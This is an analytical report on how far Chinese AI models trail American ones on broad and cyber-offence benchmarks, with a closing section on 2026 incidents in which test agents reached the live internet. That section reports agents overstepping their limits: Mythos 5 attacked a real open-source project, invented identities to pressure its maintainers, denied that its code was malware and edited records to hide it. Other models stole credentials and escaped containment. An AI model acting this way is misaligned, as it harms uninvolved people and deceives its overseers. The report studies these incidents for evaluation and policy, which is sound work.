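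CAISI's comparison also seems to omit some strong Chinese models. According to *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, notes on CAISI's chart by a reader, tomwong001, the Chinese line runs through Kimi K2.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. It does not include Z.ai's GLM-5.1 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released in April. If either was better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI overstated China's lag.

### What Epoch's index adds

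Epoch AI, an independent research organization, offers the best check on CAISI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the method resembles CAISI's but also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

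Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese score so far and counting back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher. It treats differences of up to one point as a tie. The lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The lag has been as short as four months.

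Much of that variation comes from timing. The lag grows by a day every day until a strong Chinese release cuts it by months. A measurement taken the week after such a release will therefore show a smaller lag than one taken the week before.

CAISI omitted Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how far that model trailed. Epoch rates it at 151.6. American models passed that level in November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind by Epoch's rule when it came out in April 2026. Some of the difference from CAISI's eight-month estimate comes from the choice of tests, but some may come from the choice of model.

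Epoch AI's most quoted finding is that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. An earlier Epoch analysis put the gap at three months. These figures don't strictly measure China's lag, because American companies also publish some open-weight models and Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed. People often use them that way, which is usually harmless because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

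The lag looks longer than four months when it is calculated from points. Epoch puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points and estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes the gap about seven months of progress. The two figures differ partly because American scores rise in jumps. Under Epoch's rule, a Chinese model that scores 152 counts as level with the American leader until the day that leader jumps from 150 to 153.5. A smooth trend line would have passed 152 earlier. The same data can therefore support a lag of either four or seven months.

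### Gaps in percent

The claim that the gap has closed is based largely on scores that nobody has converted into a time lag. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" and said the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 percent on a leaderboard.

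Percentage gaps between ratings mean very little because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, so a small percentage can correspond to a long delay. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek's rating is 37 percent lower than GPT-5.5's. If CAISI had added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would have been only 20 percent, although each model would still solve the same tasks.

Comparisons over time need as much caution. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts the 2.7 percent with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figure is a range in percentage points and the newer one is a single percentage, so they may not measure the same thing.

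Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, has tracked the gap on another leaderboard, LiveBench. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Chinese models trailed US models by 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September. That model scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a gap of 6 percent for July.

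This consistent series is evidence of progress. But DeepSeek's model ranked only sixth, so the five models above it were all within 2.3 points of one another. When the best models score this closely, a model can be several months behind and still score only 3 percent below the top one. Only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China has caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model to date. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, placed it third in the world on its Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, Fable 5 was 37 days old and GPT-5.6 Sol was seven.

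Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, and suggested that this lead might have collapsed. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI." The newsletter Interconnects more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk from the usual six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

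scaling01 worked out the lag on two indices. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, for which Epoch had only partial results, scaling01 calculated an unofficial score of 155.5. This put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The choice of index alone therefore changes the answer by a factor of three or more.

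This is because Kimi K3 is very uneven. By scaling01's count, tasks for agents and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. According to The Decoder, it also came first on a leaderboard where people vote on which model wrote the better web page, with a rating of 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, people would prefer Kimi's page about 57 percent of the time. But on Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90 percent.

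scaling01 concludes that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness, not general ability. That seems fair, although usefulness is not a trivial thing to be good at. An intelligence service that wants an agent to write phishing pages or sort stolen documents doesn't need a model that can do research mathematics.

Moonshot rated Kimi K3 more modestly than some Americans did. In its announcement, the company admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

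### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to track the gap over several years with a single set of tests, because every benchmark is a product of its era. Today's models all score near the top of old benchmarks, which makes the gap seem to vanish, while older models all score near zero on new ones, which hides how far apart they used to be. Indices such as the ECI reduce this problem by linking old and new benchmarks on one scale.

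The ECI shows little sign that China was catching up quickly in 2026. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind in April, as was Kimi K3 in July. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3's unofficial score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. When scaling01 fitted lines to both countries' best models, the lag was six months and the lines never crossed. CAISI's chart looks similar, with the two countries' lines rising at about the same rate, as tomwong001 notes. Five or six months is somewhat less than Epoch's average of seven for 2023 to 2025, so the lag may have shrunk slightly, but the scores are too uncertain to be sure.

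Other measures suggest faster progress. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, used data on the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. According to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware), Mozilla found in September that open models were 4.4 months behind and that the length of task they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. These rates imply that open models will draw level in about 11 months, but I would not rely on that date, because small changes in either estimate move it by years and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy for open models.

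Results after July also weakened the claim that China had caught up. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Mozilla's figures had put the best open model only three points behind the leader at the start of September.

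Some of this widening is artificial, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones. The article also suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, a projection based on reports of scarcer chips and tighter controls on distillation. It presents GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind in general intelligence, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* took that figure from Epoch's separate index of hacking ability.

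Neither CAISI nor Epoch appears to have published an official general estimate of the lag for any Chinese model released since July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. On the available evidence, the best Chinese models are probably still about half a year behind on broad tests. The lag shrank for a few weeks in the summer and has probably grown since.

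### How long until China matches today's best model

All of these figures give the age of the American models that China's best models have now matched. A government worried about a particular American model wants to know how long China will need to match it, which can be longer.

scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI. On the Chinese trend line, a model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That is about twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. Mythos Preview was well ahead of the American models before it, and Chinese developers have to cover that distance at their usual pace.

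CAISI and Epoch compare publicly available models, so their estimates also leave out models that developers haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in July, which would make the true lag longer than the one between public models. Chinese developers could be doing the same, but neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek has shown any sign of having a much better unreleased model.

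## How Chinese models score on cyber tests

A model may be further behind at hacking than it is on broad tests, or less far behind, so governments and security companies test hacking skill separately. In these tests, the best Chinese models of early summer 2026 were about four to seven months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers have since claimed much better scores, but outsiders have checked few of them.

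### What the tests measure

The easiest tests to run are isolated puzzles from hacking competitions, where players break into a small program or decipher a file to find hidden text. Players know that a solution exists and roughly where to look. CTF-Archive-Diamond, one of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, consists of such puzzles.

Tests on real software are closer to what attackers do. CyberGym measures whether a model can find known flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error. In ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, the model is told about the flaw at the start. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a faulty version of V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes it. The model then has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers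 41 flaws and 16 possible results for each, from crashing the program to running an attacker's code on the machine. The score is the share of these results that the model achieves.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

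A model that scores well on puzzles may still do poorly on a cyber range, because errors accumulate over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes would solve 95 percent of one-step puzzles but finish only 19 percent of 32-step attacks. With 99 percent accuracy per step, it would finish 72 percent of them. Real agents can retry, so these numbers are only illustrative. But puzzles also test little of an agent's ability to keep track of what it already controls, notice when an approach has failed and decide what to do next, all of which a long attack requires.

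Puzzle scores don't predict very well how good a model is at building attacks. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of the puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 66 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent.

AISI's cyber ranges have no defenders or security software, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes a range might still fail against a well-run network.

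### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and looked for the American models that had done about as well. The tests consisted of five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs on The Last Ones.

| Model | Closest match on short tasks | Lag | Closest match on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
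| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarizes this as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and was not the best American model at hacking even when it came out. V4 Pro was only five months behind on the short tasks, which makes it the clearest example of puzzle skill that does not carry over to The Last Ones.

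GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the range and then got stuck. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The cause matters for forecasts because developers everywhere are already training models to work on long tasks.

The short tasks test the skills of ordinary hackers more than those of elite ones. Of the 70 tasks, 43 are suitable for people with at most about three years of security experience, and only eight require an expert. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether Chinese developers will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Because AISI tested only hacking, it says the estimate doesn't apply to other abilities. The estimate therefore doesn't conflict with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind overall.

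AISI thinks that, if anything, it slightly underestimated the Chinese models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An intelligence service would have good reason to make that effort. The Chinese models are also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would be of little use if the model got stuck in the same place every time.

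CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and likewise found that it was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, though a state could remove those refusals. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it with no stated malicious purpose.

### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos?

Many people heard the much more alarming claim that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, which the Wall Street Journal reported in late June (cited in Asokan, 2026, *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*). *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) presented this as the outcome that American export controls were meant to prevent. NDTV added that, according to the security researchers in the Journal's report, GLM-5.2 still trailed the leading American models in many other areas.

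The claim rests largely on a test by Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested GLM-5.2 and several other models, but not Mythos, on one type of flaw, in which a web application fails to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. It scored each model by F1, a measure that is high only if the model finds most of the real flaws and raises few false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 37 percent with Opus 4.6 and 28 percent with newer Opus models.

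GLM-5.2 received a search strategy and a few pointers on what such flaws look like, but not the list of places to look that Semgrep's own product supplies. GPT-5.5 scored 20 percent in OpenAI's standard programming agent and 61 percent in Semgrep's product. The software around a model, which engineers call a harness, therefore made far more difference than the two points between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Semgrep cautioned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run."

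Graphistry, another security company, also found GLM-5.2 about level with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But it concluded only that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it could recommend for security work, which is a much weaker claim than saying it matched Mythos.

Semgrep did test Mythos two months later, in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026), although it does not specify which version. The result gives the headlines only weak support. GLM-5.2 found 16.0 percent of the real flaws and Mythos found 13.9 percent, a difference of a few bugs at most. Beating Mythos on this test is also not much of an achievement, since 14 of the 17 configurations did so, including one with the older Claude Opus 4.7.

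The comparison was also uneven. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many kinds of flaws at once, and Semgrep used a different method to judge Mythos's answers. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, the share of flaws it found varied by a factor of 6.5.

CAISI's comparison is much better evidence because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview on the same tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of the puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 66 percent. These tests don't measure how well a model searches unfamiliar code for new flaws, which is the ability the headlines were about. An earlier Semgrep experiment comes closer. According to the online essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Semgrep pointed several models, including Opus 4.6, to the exact files that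 contained two of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. None identified either flaw. GLM-5.2 was not out yet, but AISI and CAISI both rate it about level with Opus 4.6, so there is little reason to think it would have done better.

eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reached a sensible verdict at the time. The evidence showed that GLM-5.2 was useful for assisted security analysis, and it did not show broad parity with Mythos.

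### Claims by 360 and Z.ai

In the same month, the Chinese security company 360 presented Tulongfeng, an AI tool that it says finds software flaws automatically. According to NDTV, 360 described the tool as China's equivalent of Mythos, but no outside tester appears to have published results for it. Even a strong result would not necessarily show that 360 has a model as capable as Mythos Preview, because the tool's performance would also depend on its harness.

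In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists scores of 83.8 percent for Mythos 5 and 83.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, too close to GLM-5.3's to rank the three models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a harder test.

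GLM-5.3 looked weaker in outside testing. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* concluded that the model was catching up with the frontier but hadn't reached it. In Semgrep's later comparison, it found only 11.7 percent of the flaws, fewer than GLM-5.2. That test covers a single type of flaw, so it doesn't refute Z.ai's figures, but it does show that a model that scores well on one benchmark may do poorly on another.

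### Kimi K3

The most careful public test of a leading Chinese model is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. They published it on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model and before its weights were available. They ran ExploitBench and The Last Ones, and compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the American models that were best at hacking. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

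| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws used to run an attacker's code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. The row on running an attacker's code matters most, because that result lets an attacker take over a machine, and Kimi K3 never achieved it. On ExploitBench as a whole, Kimi K3 also scored below Mythos Preview's 57 percent and the 38 percent that CAISI measured for Claude Opus 4.8, though those two scores come from a slightly earlier round of tests.

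The single complete attack on The Last Ones is still significant. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. Many real organizations have networks like this. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the test attacks.

The testers call these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and their overall cyber rating for the model is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wide margin of error. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters on requests, to measure what those models could do at their best. This is the right way to compare capability, but the American advantage is smaller for someone who has only the public versions, because the filters block much of this work.

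Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran Kimi K3 on its own hardware and found a similar pattern. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short, well-defined tasks. Kimi K3 was also the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios; GLM-5.2 had solved none. American closed models first did this in early 2026, so Kimi K3 was roughly half a year behind on that measure. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve research on real software, it made progress but produced no verified solution. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 mainly lacks reliability over long operations and, to a lesser extent, security knowledge.

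### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Three months later, Moonshot AI tried to build a model that was better at programming but worse at hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced it in October as the company's most capable open-weight model, with major advances in coding, 3D modeling and financial research. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

During development, Moonshot noticed that hacking material had entered two stages of training. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, these were mid-training, when a model studies additional selected text, and reinforcement learning, when it practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed the hacking material from both stages and kept the general programming material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model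 as fears grow* quotes the company's aim to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

To measure the effect of the filtering, Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without it. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5 percent and the filtered one 81.0 percent. The filtered version still scored far higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33 percent according to Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

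The score rose by 48 points with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain. This slightly understates the filter's effect, because points are harder to gain near the top of a scale. The filtered model failed on 19 percent of tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 percent. On a logarithmic scale of the odds of success, like CAISI's, the filter removed about a quarter of the gain.

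Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also made the model better at hacking. This is plausible, because a programmer who can trace how a large program works and why it fails has most of the skills needed to find its weaknesses. Anthropic said the same about Mythos Preview, and Z.ai similarly reported that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up the later stages of training. All three companies have some interest in describing the skill as accidental, but of the three, only Moonshot has published a comparison of the same model with and without the hacking data.

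*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two unsolved questions: whether filtering can limit a dangerous skill that is closely tied to a useful one, and whether such skills can emerge from harmless data. K3.1 Pro suggests that they can emerge this way, at least for hacking. Colville reasonably concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding ability keeps improving.

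This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3, so the new model started with what its predecessor had learned about security. A model trained without hacking material at any stage might be weaker. Second, we don't know how thorough the filter was. Some of the 48 points could come from hacking material that Moonshot missed, and only the company can check. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's section on hacking unusually frank, but notes that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report.

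The scores of K3.1 Pro come from several tests, which are easy to mix up. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on a Chinese technology site, reproduces Moonshot's table of results:

| Test | K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's internal test | 81.0 | 57.1 | – | – | – |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | 83.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
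| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

On the internal test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7, above the filtered K3.1 Pro but below the unfiltered version. On the two public tests, the American models scored much higher, and GPT-6 Astra scored twice as high as K3.1 Pro on ExploitGym. The American models' scores may be too low, because Moonshot ran them in versions that can pass a request to a different model.

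Mythos 5 isn't in the table, but Colville writes that it beat K3.1 Pro by only 3 points on "a key cybersecurity benchmark," which he doesn't name. One close score is weak evidence that the two models are equally good at hacking.

A comparison with the older Mythos Preview is more worrying. Moonshot's score of 74.7 percent on ExploitBench is well above the 57 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, and about the same as the average of the leading American models in July. If the scores are comparable, a Chinese open-weight model passed Mythos Preview on this test less than seven months after Anthropic announced it, several months earlier than the trend in general ability suggested. They may not be comparable, because CAISI used its own version of the test and Moonshot reported its own score. The increase from 32 to 75 percent in three months is also so large that it would be more convincing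 if someone else reproduced it.

The outside evidence so far comes from Artificial Analysis, which ran its own hacking tests on K3.1 Pro. According to Colville, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model and noted that the model refused nothing on safety grounds. The tests confirm that K3.1 Pro is strong for an open-weight model, but not that it matches any Mythos model.

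The filter is a small obstacle for a state. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on hacking material, and a security service has plenty of that from its own operations. This training might not recover all of the 9.5 points, but the model already scores 81 without it. Moonshot also trained the unfiltered version, at least for testing. Nothing indicates that the company has shared it with the Chinese government, but the government could seek that version from Moonshot instead of building its own.

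## What happened when AI agents reached the open internet

Hacking tests measure whether a model can do what its operator asks. A state using such a model on live networks would also need it to avoid affecting systems other than its targets. No public record shows a military or intelligence service losing control of a frontier agent. The closest evidence comes from tests in which agents could reach the real internet, either because the testers allowed it or because the isolation failed. Several of these tests went wrong in the summer of 2026, and one of the best documented was at AISI, a British government body.

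### AISI's 122 runs

In late July, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks and retrieve a piece of hidden data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify what the agents could use the internet for, as OpenAI (2026) notes.

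In 10 of the 122 runs, or 8 percent, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These shares are rough because there were so few runs. Mythos 5's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 11 and 35 percent. The five other models averaged only nine runs each, and a model that goes too far in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 13 percent chance of completing nine without incident.

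The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind. In its one bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol used access details that another company's agent had left in public.

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single long effort. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this effort. The agent found a public open-source project, which it apparently thought was part of the exercise, and tried to get malicious code into it. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

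The maintainers were the main targets, but the agent also tried to persuade strangers, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and helped AISI remove what the agents had left there. GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside companies and put attack code on a server that anyone on the internet could reach, although the setup did not work.

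AISI found that no harm resulted, mainly because a maintainer refused the code. The institute didn't notice the activity until July 28, three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI then stopped everything within about an hour. It admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert. It also admits that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

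### Why the agents went too far

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute was also unimpressed by talk of AI going rogue. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

People created the conditions that led the agents to attack something, but that doesn't explain why one of them spent more than a day on a stranger's software project when its instructions listed the networks it was supposed to attack.

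The agents behaved this way partly because the task was hard and AISI had mistakenly made it harder. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and went beyond the exercise anyway. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because nobody had thought it necessary with earlier models.

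It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 thought the people it was deceiving were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the situation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October. They gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm. Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with attacks that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. It also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test.

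The researchers then edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 attacked just as often, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express.

The targets in these experiments were simulated, so Mythos 5's conclusion that nobody was at risk was correct, although badly reasoned. The model might behave differently on a network that gave no hint of being a test. But the original targets in July were real, and the model's reasoning then also often treated them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, especially for an agent whose operators train and test it on simulated networks before using it on real ones.

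Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original run. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of its replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent of theirs. The 83 percent is not comparable with the 21 percent in the table, which counts whole runs from the beginning. The replays do suggest that the July attack was not a chance event and that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to this behavior.

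Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and The Indian Express names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them.

### Other incidents that summer

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and that the agents had reduced safeguards when they gained access to outside systems.

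Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked real systems during security tests, after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left them connected to the internet. The models stole login details and uploaded malware, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). In a test by Irregular, an OpenAI model broke into a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name. Meta reported that one of its models had exploited a flaw at another company after a similar testing error.

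Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to lumping these incidents together. He says OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic and Meta connected their models to the internet by accident and AISI did so deliberately. But in all of these cases, he told Scientific American, nobody was monitoring the agents.

In the one Chinese case, which was much milder, Kimi K3 reached the internet during a test in August and looked up the answers, but did not attack anyone. Many reports got the circumstances wrong. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, said the model had escaped a sandbox from AISI. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox*, an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, even placed the test in the UK.

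Frontier Security, an American startup, ran the test in which Kimi K3 reached GitHub. It used Inspect, a free tool that AISI publishes, and had misconfigured the isolation. AISI called the company's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users have to configure the tool themselves, according to Ticong (2026), *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model." The episode doesn't support this, since looking up answers takes little hacking skill. Kimi K3 also scored well below the leading American models on cyber tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Frontier argues more convincingly in The Next Web (2026) that the American models were unreleased or had lowered safeguards, whereas anyone can download Kimi K3.

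### How much this says about states

AISI stresses that its test conditions don't reflect how companies release their models. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, likewise warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI. That warning holds for ordinary use, but the test conditions make the July runs more relevant to unsandboxed state deployment, because a state hacking unit would also want an agent with internet access and no filters.

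The comparison is still loose because a military might supervise its agents much more closely than AISI did, with an officer watching the agent work and approving each new target. It would have good reason to, since people caught the Mythos 5 agent on a platform where anyone could read its messages.

A state could also be less careful than AISI. AISI turned off outer filters, but it used models whose developers had trained them to behave well. A state that retrains a model to stop refusing requests may also weaken the model's other good behavior, though the July runs did not test this.

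An intelligence service would also define "unsanctioned" differently. Inventing an identity to fool a software maintainer is ordinary espionage, and a service might welcome an agent that thought of it. The service would worry more about the agent's choice of target, because the maintainer's project had nothing to do with the task.

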